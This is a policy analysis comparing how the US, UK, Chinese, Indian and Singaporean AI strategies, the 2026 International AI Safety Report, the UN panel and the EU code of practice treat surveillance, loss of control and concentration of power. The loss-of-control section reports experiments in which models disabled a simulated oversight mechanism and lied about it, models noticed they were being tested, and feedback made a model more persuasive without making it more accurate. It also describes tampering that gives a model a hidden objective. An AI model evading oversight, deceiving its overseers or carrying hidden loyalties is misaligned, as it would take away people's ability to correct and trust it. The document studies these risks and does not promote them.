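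The eventual text may also differ less from version 1.0 than the instruction suggests. Version 1.0 recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and NIST would clearly have to cut that. But it also recommends that they assess the environmental impact of training a model, and NIST could keep that recommendation while removing every reference to climate change.

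### Britain and the November 2026 statement

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, is mostly about growth, like the American plan. Its 50 recommendations cover subjects such as computing power, public data and the use of AI in public services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported on progress in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). Readers have to look at speeches and the government's national security work to learn which AI risks it fears.

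In national AI strategies, "control" has had more than one meaning. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (DSIT, 2026) summarises an April 2026 speech by the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall. She meant that Britain should depend less on other countries for AI. A keyword search for "control over AI" would return her speech alongside warnings about AI systems that nobody can stop.

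The House of Lords Library records that current and previous UK governments accepted the risk of loss of control and supported work to reduce it. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the risk "is taken seriously by many experts". This wording is cautious, since a minister can report what experts think without agreeing with them.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham was much less cautious on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warns that AI is advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" and calls this "a dangerous tipping point". In his account, AI takes over the work of developing AI, then improves in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The account is short, but it explains how the harm could come about, so loss of control counts as analysed.

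Burnham had asked the government's AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government released this expert advice on the same day as Burnham's alarming claim, which it supports.

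Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four "guardrails". The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice when it fails and intervene. The second is that developers disclose risks and incidents, and the third is that independent experts can check their work. The fourth is that AI should serve science and medicine and be "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

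The word "we" in the first guardrail is a problem because it could mean whoever controls the AI. The phone-monitoring platform in Mali would pass easily, since it does what its owners want and they can step in whenever they like. The fourth guardrail might exclude it, but only if "bad actors" can include governments. Nothing in Burnham's statement suggests that he had governments in mind, and he says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. Government misuse and power seizure are both left out without comment, and in both the problem is the person in control of the AI.

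Burnham's statement leaves out surveillance, which is close to what diplomatic pressure would produce. The compact he hopes to negotiate needs the agreement of the G20's members, who include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. All of them can sign a sentence saying that humans must control machines, but they would not all sign one saying that the police must not use machines to find demonstrators. Burnham could have mentioned surveillance in a statement to the British public, but he was also describing the compact.

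Burnham's statement may have left out surveillance simply because it is a news release about one new danger, and he might have written about surveillance on another day. His predecessor, Keir Starmer, had raised a different scenario in June, warning in the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* that without guardrails "wealth and power might become concentrated in fewer hands". The speech mentions this only briefly before turning to children's safety online, but it shows that a British prime minister could raise a risk that implicates large companies, most of them American.

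Cyberattack is the only other scenario Burnham's statement covers in any depth. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's defences. A bill now before Parliament would tighten security rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules do not currently cover the government's own services, but ministers have promised an amendment that commits them to review whether to include those services.

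Elsewhere, Britain sets some limits on official use of AI. A standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public, with exceptions for national security. The records let people find out that a tool exists, but the standard doesn't forbid the use of any tool.

### The public and the classified risk register

The British government assesses possible national emergencies in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which helps ministers and emergency planners decide what to prepare for. It also publishes a version for the public, the National Risk Register, whose 2025 edition lists nearly 90 risks.

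Both use the same method. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, a severe version of the event that is still plausible enough to plan for. They score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and place it on a grid. For accidents and natural disasters, they estimate the likelihood over five years. For attacks, they look only two years ahead because attackers' intentions and abilities change quickly. They rely partly on intelligence about those intentions and abilities.

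Officials can omit or generalise material in what they publish if it would reveal intelligence, point an attacker to a weakness or harm a company. A reader might learn that an attack on some type of infrastructure is possible and how bad it could be, but not which site officials had in mind or which group they suspect. Officials who withhold details for security reasons should still name the risk, as they do here.

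A risk may be missing from the public register because officials never assessed it, or because they assessed it and kept the result in the classified version. An outsider can't tell which, and a freedom-of-information request is unlikely to help because the law exempts national security material. In 2021 a House of Lords committee complained about the secrecy of the process and recommended publishing far more. The 2023 edition of the register was more open than earlier ones, so the amount withheld depends partly on policy and can change.

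AI fits the register badly because the register covers acute risks, which are events with a beginning that emergency services must respond to, such as a flood or a bombing. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years and makes other emergencies worse, and it published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025. An AI-assisted cyberattack can still appear in the register as a cyberattack. Loss of control is harder to include because nobody can confidently say how likely it is within five years. The House of Lords Library says more generally that uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control makes policy on it difficult.

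There is also no reason to expect the register to cover government misuse of AI, because it lists emergencies for the state to manage, and officials don't write contingency plans for stopping their own ministers. Its omission of surveillance is therefore much weaker evidence of reputational pressure than the American plan's half-sentence about China.

### China, India and Singapore

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) comes from a national cybersecurity standards committee working under the country's internet regulator. Unlike the American and British plans, it is a document about risk, so its omissions are more revealing. Lack of space or an interest in promoting investment can't explain much of what it leaves out.

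The framework gives more weight to loss of control than anything the White House has published. The first edition, in 2024, already included the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take power from humans. The committee made preventing loss of control one of the second edition's principles. The framework also covers cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion, and terrorists or extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The first edition objected to unnamed countries that use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of AI components, almost certainly a reference to the United States and its allies.

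China's AI Safety Governance Framework does not include state surveillance among its categories of risk. The leaked bulletins from Xinjiang had been public for almost six years when the second edition appeared, so the committee can't have lacked evidence. A separate law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies and requires officials to stay within their legal powers. Officials must also tell people that they are collecting data about them, except when this would interfere with official duties, as it nearly always would when police are looking for dissidents.

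The Indian government's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, say little about danger and openly favour speed. One of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint. They still list loss of control among the main types of risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security, and give it a few lines, about as much as most of the others. They treat it as a practical problem of keeping people in charge of important systems, and recommend human oversight at critical points.

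The wrongdoers in the Indian text are mainly deepfake makers, hostile foreigners and careless companies. The state's surveillance of its own citizens is not one of the main types of wrongdoing it covers. The companion law, India's data protection act of 2023, offers less protection against such surveillance than it first appears to, because the central government can exempt any state agency from its rules on grounds such as security or public order.

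Singapore relies heavily on guidance for industry, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and in January 2026 it issued a framework on AI agents. The framework covers the risk that agents make mistakes, exceed their permissions or leak data. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval for important steps. These measures are useful against the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six months later, but the harm the framework describes is a botched transaction, after which the organisation can still switch the agent off. Loss of control in the full sense appears in a separate 2025 agreement on research priorities, which Singapore organised among scientists from several countries, including China and the United States.

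Singapore's main privacy law does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate government rules. A company can work out from the agent framework what the state expects of it, but citizens would learn very little from either document about how the state itself will act.

### Surveillance and loss of control in the five countries

The two scenarios chosen earlier as a test give different results in different countries.

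| Country | Government misuse | Loss of control | Companion rules on the state's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bare mention in the action plan, of China only | Silent absence in the plan and the June 2026 order; a clause on unintended hacking in the September accord | Budget office memorandum; national security systems exempt |
| United Kingdom | Silent absence in the November 2026 statement | Analysed in the same statement | Published records of algorithmic tools; exceptions for national security |
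| China | Absent from the framework's risk categories | Analysed, and one of the guiding principles | Privacy law; officials need not give notice if it would impede their duties |
| India | Absent from the guidelines' main types of risk | Named, with a short explanation | Data protection act; the government may exempt its agencies |
| Singapore | Absent from the main risks in the agent framework | Unauthorised actions by agents; the full scenario only in a separate research agreement | Separate government rules; the main privacy law excludes public agencies |

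The second column is emptier than the third, but it would be fuller if the strength of the evidence decided what governments write about. Thin evidence may well explain why the United States left out loss of control in 2025, but it can't explain why all five governments leave out their own surveillance.

Diplomatic pressure explains the British case better than the others. It can't account for the American plan, which criticises China by name, or for the work of a standards committee in Beijing, which doesn't need foreign signatures. Reputational pressure fits all five cases, but so does the more mundane explanation that governments write AI strategies to tell companies and foreigners how to behave, and leave their own conduct to privacy and security law. This second explanation doesn't require officials to be hiding anything.

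The companion rules are the best way to choose between these explanations. If governments had left surveillance to another branch of law, that branch should cover it. In these five countries, it mostly covers ordinary agencies, such as a benefits office or a tax authority, and either exempts security bodies or lets the government exempt them. The European Union's AI Act also has a national security exemption. Yet most of the best evidence of government misuse concerns security bodies, such as the police in Xinjiang and probably the intelligence service in Mali. There can be good reasons to exempt such bodies from publishing what they do, but a government could still acknowledge in its public strategy that its own security services could misuse AI.

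## International scientific assessments

The five national documents above say almost nothing about surveillance by their own governments. International assessments say only a little more, although the scientists who write them don't speak for a government and so should find the subject easier. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* devotes its longest section on any risk to loss of control and mentions government surveillance in a sentence near the end. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 lists governments among those who use AI to monitor people, but it describes no case and leaves out military AI entirely.

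No government could veto either text, so censorship is an unlikely explanation. The mandates, the division of work between the two groups, and the writers' own caution are more plausible explanations.

### Mandate, money and the last word

Both groups say they had full discretion over what they wrote. They differ in who asked for the work, who supports it and who checked it.

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
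|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 |
| Subject | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Support | Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec; the British Crown owns the copyright | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; staff from several UN bodies |
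| Review of drafts | Subject experts, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | The 40 members; wider consultation with outside experts comes later |
| Last word | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
| Length without references | About 130 pages | About 36 pages |

Governments can influence the UN panel before and between its reports. The Secretary-General had to consider their nominations when choosing members, and no more than two members may share a nationality, according to the United Nations FAQ. The panel also offers to take on new tasks from member states. But members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and the UN University staff who helped with the drafting answered to the panel on content. Two officials from the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs, so the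 panel had access to people who knew the evidence on surveillance.

Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated experts to comment on the 2026 draft. The list includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States. It is probably complete, since it matches the stated total of "over 30". The first edition, in January 2025, had an American nominee from the Commerce Department.

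The list comes with no explanation for the change. The United States may have decided to stay away, though this is only a guess. The first edition appeared nine days after President Trump took office, and his administration has since argued against most regulation of AI, so such a decision would be consistent with that position. The project lost little American expertise. Its writers included researchers from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all commented on the draft. The absence also does not help explain the thin coverage of surveillance, because the US government had one less way to object without a nominated reviewer.

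### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The second edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues analyse eight of these risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. A footnote lists some of the subjects they dropped, such as bias and copyright.

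They give two reasons for narrowing the scope. First, policymakers most need a careful review where the science is thinnest, because there they have to choose between acting too early on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. Second, other groups, including the UN panel, also look at AI's broader effects, such as those on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

The second reason comes close to explicitly excluding government surveillance. The writers don't mention surveillance, but they name the two fields where most people would place it. Readers therefore learn early in the report that it mostly leaves human rights to others.

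In February 2026, the UN panel had not yet started work on the dropped subjects. It first met in March and covered most of them in July, but neither group covered copyright in any depth. The panel mentions it only twice, once as a matter on which investors want legal clarity and once in a list of questions for further study.

Bengio and colleagues also apply the limit to frontier risks loosely. They discuss apps that schoolchildren use to make fake nude images of classmates, which hardly require a frontier model, and include a box on companion chatbots and loneliness. If those subjects qualify, so does a security service's use of a chatbot to track dissidents. Evidence of that was available in time, since OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently working on a tool to monitor protests for Chinese security services.

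Neither edition has a section on government misuse, so the second edition's narrower scope did not remove one. The first edition had a section on market concentration that the second leaves out, although the footnote doesn't list market concentration among the dropped subjects.

### Loss of control in the 2026 Safety Report

The section on loss of control is eight pages long. Bengio and colleagues define the scenario in much the same way as the list above, and add that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that three conditions would all have to hold at the same time for the scenario to occur.

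First, AI systems would need abilities such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. Researchers have seen crude versions of these abilities in laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false answers when asked about it. Other models can tell when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. But at the time of writing, AI agents still lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from simple obstacles.

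Second, the systems would have to be inclined to use those abilities against people's wishes. Someone might instruct them to, but the more common worry is that training goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location, so it had learned something other than what they meant to teach it. In another experiment, people's feedback made a model better at convincing them that its answers were right, without improving the answers.

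Third, people would have to put such systems where they could do damage. A model with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself to other machines, whereas a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require. They report that some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others find the whole scenario implausible. These findings rest on work from before December 2025. The test incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 bear mainly on the third condition, since a developer's restrictions on a model's access can fail. Several of the models got onto the internet because someone had configured a test wrongly.

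The United Nations panel is more alarmed. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current methods of oversight can't deal with agents that hide their intentions. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which may speed up progress and so make control harder. The panel doesn't mention the experts who consider loss of control implausible. Bengio chairs both groups, so the difference in tone probably comes more from the panel's shorter format and five more months of evidence than from a difference of opinion.

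Neither group shows the reluctance to be dramatic that Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists. If the groups had required the strongest evidence for the most alarming claims, the section on loss of control would have been among the shortest.

### Surveillance and concentration of power in the 2026 Safety Report

The absence of a chapter on government misuse doesn't prove that the subject is missing. The sections most likely to cover it are those on manipulation, loss of control, human autonomy and society's resilience to AI.

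In the section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues blame criminals, companies selling products, and "political actors" who spread extremist views. They summarise an experiment in which AI-written propaganda changed readers' opinions nearly as much as real covert propaganda did (21 percentage points against 23), but they don't discuss governments that use such text on their own citizens. The section on loss of control is about AI systems escaping human control, and the section on autonomy is about individuals who rely too heavily on chatbots. They only briefly consider whether weaker judgement could leave people unable to oversee AI in important institutions, a possibility they call "highly speculative".

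Surveillance gets only a bare mention, in the section on resilience: AI that helps a government understand its population by analysing large amounts of data "could also enable surveillance and social control". The sentence appears in a passage about defensive tools that can backfire. It gives no example, and the text then moves straight to biosecurity.

States do appear elsewhere in the text as wrongdoers. Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that "state-sponsored attackers" use AI for cyberattacks, and they describe an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90% of the work. They don't say which states are involved. Writers under diplomatic pressure would probably avoid accusing any state, and leaving the states unnamed is a milder form of that avoidance. Every government can agree that states hack one another if none is named. Domestic repression is harder to discuss without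 identifying countries, because the best-known cases are associated with particular ones.

One of the two ministers who contributed forewords promises more than the scientists deliver. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that the 2026 edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The first two have sections and the third doesn't. The subject turns up in fragments:

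- In the section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues say that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of companies.
- In a passage on governance, they note that a few models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie services that billions of people use. The danger they see is that a fault in one model would spread to everything built on it. They don't discuss the power this gives the owners.
- In a box on attacks against AI systems, they explain that someone could tamper with a model during its development and give it a hidden objective. A small group might thereby "gain significant, covert influence" over very capable models.

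The box describes the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but it doesn't go on to describe a coup or anything else the group might do with its influence. Ignorance can't explain the omission, because Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the report's writing group. The box is properly cautious in noting that nobody has established whether tampering would work in practice, and that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. Three paragraphs is about the right length for a mechanism with no recorded case. Their placement under cyberattacks is odd, though, since a reader interested in threats to democracy wouldn't think to look there.

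### The UN panel on governments and "novice private actors"

In its executive summary, the United Nations panel warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". But when it discusses future malicious use, it mentions only "novice private actors", who might use AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation or biotechnology. A reader could conclude that the panel sees governments as only an abstract danger and expects the actual harm to come from amateurs.

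The main text supports this only in part. In its findings on human rights, the panel writes that AI allows monitoring of whole populations and greater "societal control by governments and businesses". It explains that AI makes it worthwhile to collect and keep ever more personal data. It also cites a 37-country study in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, probably because the models had learned from text those governments influenced. So the panel does cover government misuse, though briefly, and identifies who is responsible.

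The panel goes into most detail on the concentration of economic power. At several stages of AI chip production, a single company holds at least 80% of the market. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel warns of captured regulators and of countries that depend on foreign suppliers able to cut them off. It says much less about how any of this would lead to authoritarian rule, and mentions power seizure only in passing.

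However, the panel leaves out states when it discusses attacks. It considers biological weapons only in the hands of private or non-state actors, and it describes the cyberattackers it documents as "criminals and bad actors". Yet Bengio's other group had reported strong evidence of state-sponsored hacking five months earlier, in a text that the panel cites repeatedly. In a box on open-source models, the panel also supports a remark about malware by citing Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign. Anthropic blamed the campaign on a suspected state group, but the panel doesn't say who was behind it.

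As the panel says, the ban on military subjects explains the biological half of this. It might also explain the cyber half, since many states run hacking through their armed forces, but the panel doesn't claim this. The phrase "novice private actors" also has an innocent reading, since AI may help the least skilled people most and states already employ experts. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but less so for surveillance or hacking. The Malian phone-monitoring platform shows how much AI can do for a government short of engineers.

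The panel freely names countries that have done something useful, citing eye screening in India, translation for health workers in Rwanda and a tutoring experiment in Türkiye. It is less open in a box on elections, which describes fake calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" that told people not to vote in a primary. The box does not say that the voice was Joe Biden's or that the primary was New Hampshire's in 2024. The panel mentions Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote.

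The panel leaves companies unnamed, as it does governments. It recounts the death of a 14-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, but doesn't name the chatbot's maker. Diplomatic caution could explain why it doesn't name governments, but not why it doesn't name the company. A general habit of not naming the accused, perhaps for legal reasons, would explain both.

Surveillance appears in the main text but is also missing from the parts that busy people read, the executive summary and the press release. In the press release, the United Nations (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that AI might cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, so they might be responsible for omissions there, but here the panel itself chose what to put in the summary. Any summary has to leave out most of the underlying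 material, but this one includes crimes by novices that have yet to happen.

The table compares the two assessments on all twelve scenarios. "No section" is a weaker finding than a silent absence, because an assessment may still mention a risk in passing without giving it a section.

| Scenario | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations panel |
|---|---|---|
| Government misuse | Bare mention | Analysed briefly, with no case |
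| Power seizure | Hidden influence over models analysed in a box; no coup | Bare mention |
| Loss of control | Analysed at length | Analysed |
| Military use | No section | Declared exclusion |
| Misuse by a company's leadership | No section | Silent absence |
| Harm from internal deployment | No section | Only as a route to loss of control |
| Biological or chemical attack | Analysed | Missing actor: states |
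| Cyberattack | Analysed, including unnamed states | Missing actor: states |
| Mass manipulation | Analysed | Analysed, including states that control the media |
| Concentration of economic power | In fragments | Analysed |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Analysed briefly | Mostly individuals' over-reliance on AI |
| Interactions among many agents | Analysed | Analysed |

Together, the two assessments cover more of the list than either does alone, as intended. Misuse by a company's own leadership gets the least coverage. The panel observes that many decisions about training, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", but it doesn't consider that the people who make those decisions might abuse that power.

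### Military AI and the forums that discuss it

Resolution 79/325 excludes military matters from the remit of both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the meeting where the panel presents its findings to governments.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations FAQ. Any member could have insisted on a vote, and countries with large AI weapons programmes had an obvious interest in keeping a scientific panel away from those programmes. Neither the resolution nor the panel's report records whether any of these countries made the limit on the panel's scope a condition of their support. The limit is public and the panel quotes it, so readers can see where the gap is.

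The panel concentrates on general-purpose models, but the limit excludes their military uses, even though the same model can write a company's marketing and help choose targets. The panel could not discuss the Minab strike, which took place four months before its report, although the targeting system used there reportedly ran Claude.

Governments have discussed military AI elsewhere, in talks on autonomous weapons held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so they would not cover the Minab strike if Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision.

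In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The summits also cover systems that only advise commanders, but their declarations are not binding. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. The treaty banning biological weapons provides no inspectors, so it offers little help in finding out whether a state is using AI to develop them.

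Division of work is therefore a fair explanation for part of the exclusion. But these forums don't provide what the panel does, a regular review of the evidence by scientists whom the General Assembly appointed. Independent institutes do some of this work. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), for example, studies military AI and publishes a yearbook on armaments and conflict. But governments didn't commission its work and have no meeting at which they must hear the results. A diplomat who wants to know how often AI targeting goes wrong has to piece the answer together from journalists, campaigners and the armed forces.

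### What a narrow scope buys

There is a good case for leaving some subjects out. A group that covers fewer subjects can examine each one more thoroughly, and avoiding the most divisive ones makes the group more likely to exist.

The two texts give this argument some support on thoroughness. Bengio and colleagues end each risk section with the gaps in the evidence, possible remedies and the difficulties for policymakers. The United Nations panel covers topics from crop forecasts to child safety in about a quarter of the space, and it made some slips. For example, its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text says roughly 60% compared with 1940, and specifies that the figure is for the United States only.

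The panel is also inconsistent about elections. In one section it says there are documented cases of AI deepfakes "heavily" influencing them, but in the later box it says experts disagree about whether recent examples show AI interference. Bengio and colleagues are more careful. They found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory, and they cite a figure of about 1% for the share of social media posts flagged as misleading that were AI-generated.

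This may be due to the panel's schedule rather than its breadth. Its members had three months, during which they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Any group would make mistakes at that speed, and the panel calls the result preliminary.

The argument about agreement is harder to test, because nobody can observe the panel that a wider mandate would have produced. Still, the members, who include nationals of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, reached broad agreement on a text that names governments as users of mass surveillance. Not having to endorse every point presumably helped. They probably could not have agreed as broadly on a chapter about one another's armies.

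A report with a narrow scope can still be specific within it. The panel's mandate covers human rights, and police surveillance isn't a military matter, so nothing in the resolution stopped the panel from including a brief citation of the Moscow judgment or the Xinjiang files. Bengio and colleagues could have kept to frontier risks and added a short paragraph on where to find the evidence they had left to others.

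The panel can still fill the gap before its comprehensive report in 2027, because it may publish shorter briefs on subjects of its choice. The subjects it has suggested include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. Surveillance isn't on the list, but the panel can add to it.

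## Differences between drafts and final texts

Earlier drafts can often show whether a risk missing from the final text was overlooked or removed. If a risk is on a list in December and gone by March, the writers knew about it and once thought it worth including. The dates of the drafts also let readers look up who was asking for what in the weeks between them.

Drafters can play down a risk without deleting it, by moving it from a compulsory list to an optional one or replacing a specific word with a vague one. Someone who reads only the final text would notice neither change.

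The official reports discussed so far offer little of this evidence. AI companies publish successive versions of their safety frameworks, but each is a finished policy. Better records come from other documents in which governments and companies argue over the same risks, such as the EU's code of practice for AI developers, European treaties and laws, and the declarations of AI summits. The best-studied case is in climate science.

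### The list of risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law defines these as large-scale harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society that are specific to such models' capabilities. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and signing it helps companies show that they comply with the law. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the groups that wrote the code, and its list of risks changed in every version.

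| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Named | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Named | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Named | Required, with election interference as an example | Required, without that example | Required, with a reference to democratic processes |
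| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Surveillance | Not among the six named risks | Optional | Word removed; "privacy" stays | Word absent; "privacy" stays |
| Concentration of power | Not among the six named risks | Absent | Absent | Optional |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the use of AI to automate AI research as the sixth risk in the first draft. The drafters later made it part of the loss-of-control risk.

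The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, introduced two lists of risks. Companies had to treat the five risks on the first list as systemic, but committed only to "considering" those on the second, which included "privacy infringements and surveillance" without specifying whose surveillance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same drafters, moved discrimination to the second list and relabelled that list as risks for "potential consideration".

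The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is slightly firmer. Signatories "will draw upon" the optional examples when they look for further risks, though they can still conclude that none is systemic. The final text also added a possible source of risk, capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights. The main list included loss of control in every version but never government misuse.

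The drafters dropped a question about actors even earlier. In the first draft, they asked in whose hands a risk might lie, according to *EU's draft AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the second draft, the corresponding questions are about how quickly a harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a small group could cause it. A company working through those questions would have less reason to ask whether the small group might be a government. The drafters don't mention this change in their note on changes to the list.

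The second draft also states how the drafters chose the required risks. They considered whether developers could assess a risk, which supports the explanation that official writers favour what they can measure. They also considered whether major international frameworks, including the interim version of Bengio's scientific report and a United Nations report, already recognised it. With that criterion, a risk can be left out of one official report because it was left out of an earlier one. The drafters removed both criteria in March because the criteria might change or depend on a company's circumstances, but four of the five risks chosen with them stayed on the list.

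### What companies, legislators and campaigners asked for

The clearest match between a lobbying request and a change to the text concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU member states. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and it became optional in March. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

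Hugging Face objected to the required list of risks from the first draft onwards. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the company called cyberattack by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks and argued that the list would shut out smaller developers, but the drafters kept all four.

Campaigners and legislators asked for the opposite of what Google and Microsoft wanted. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the responsible EU commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, protested against the "downgrading" of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The letter is only partly right about the drafts, because both types of image were already on the weaker list in December and discrimination was the only risk that left the required list in March. Legislators complained in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI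 code* (2025) that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic".

The final code restores the link between manipulation and democratic processes, and it adds concentration of power to the optional examples. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that the companies had "obtained important concessions".

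The US government also objected, but too late to explain the change in March. At the end of April, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU had sent the European Commission a letter opposing the code. Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in general terms in February, so the drafters knew of American hostility before the letter. Nobody has published an American request from that time about discrimination or surveillance.

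Access to the drafters was unequal, whether or not this affected the text. They invited model developers to separate workshops, and nearly half of the companies on the reported list were American. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on which ones the chairs should hear, and they couldn't unmute themselves in meetings. Campaigners got one workshop, after the third draft, where organisers told them to expect only minor changes. This resembles the procedures Bachrach and Baratz described, which make some grievances harder to raise, although the consultation was still more open than most treaty negotiations.

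### What a matching request proves

When an edit matches an earlier request, it shows that someone asked for the change before the drafters made it, but not that the request caused the edit. The drafters received 336 written submissions on the second draft, so nearly any change they made would have pleased somebody.

Large organisations also make more requests. Suppose the drafters accept one request in ten from everyone. A company that makes 60 requests can then expect six successes, while a charity that makes five will probably get one or none. The company's six successes are real matches, but they aren't evidence of special influence. To find such evidence, an investigator needs to compare the share of each group's requests that the drafters accepted, which means counting the rejected requests too. Crippa and Bayer made this kind of comparison for climate reports, and even their results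 allowed several explanations.

The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least used the same source. It is weaker evidence against the drafters, and the case against them would be stronger if an unusual phrase from the papers had appeared in the code.

The drafters said they moved discrimination and other risks because these, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". For discrimination, this is partly true. The AI Act has separate rules for systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and the company that builds such a system knows more about its use than the developer of the underlying model. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that existing laws don't deal with the risks to rights that come from the models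 themselves. A flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, so it makes sense to check the model too.

Company pressure probably contributed to the change on discrimination. The request came before the change, the companies had a clear interest in it, and they could threaten to refuse to sign the voluntary code. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign". This resembles diplomatic pressure, with companies in the place of governments. The evidence that company pressure led to the removal of "surveillance" is far weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no request to remove the word, and the drafters may have thought that "privacy" covered it.

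### National security in the EU's AI Act

The drafters' defence is weaker for government misuse, because the laws they pointed to mostly exempt security services. The EU's main data protection law doesn't apply to national security, and police investigations come under a separate directive. The AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses.

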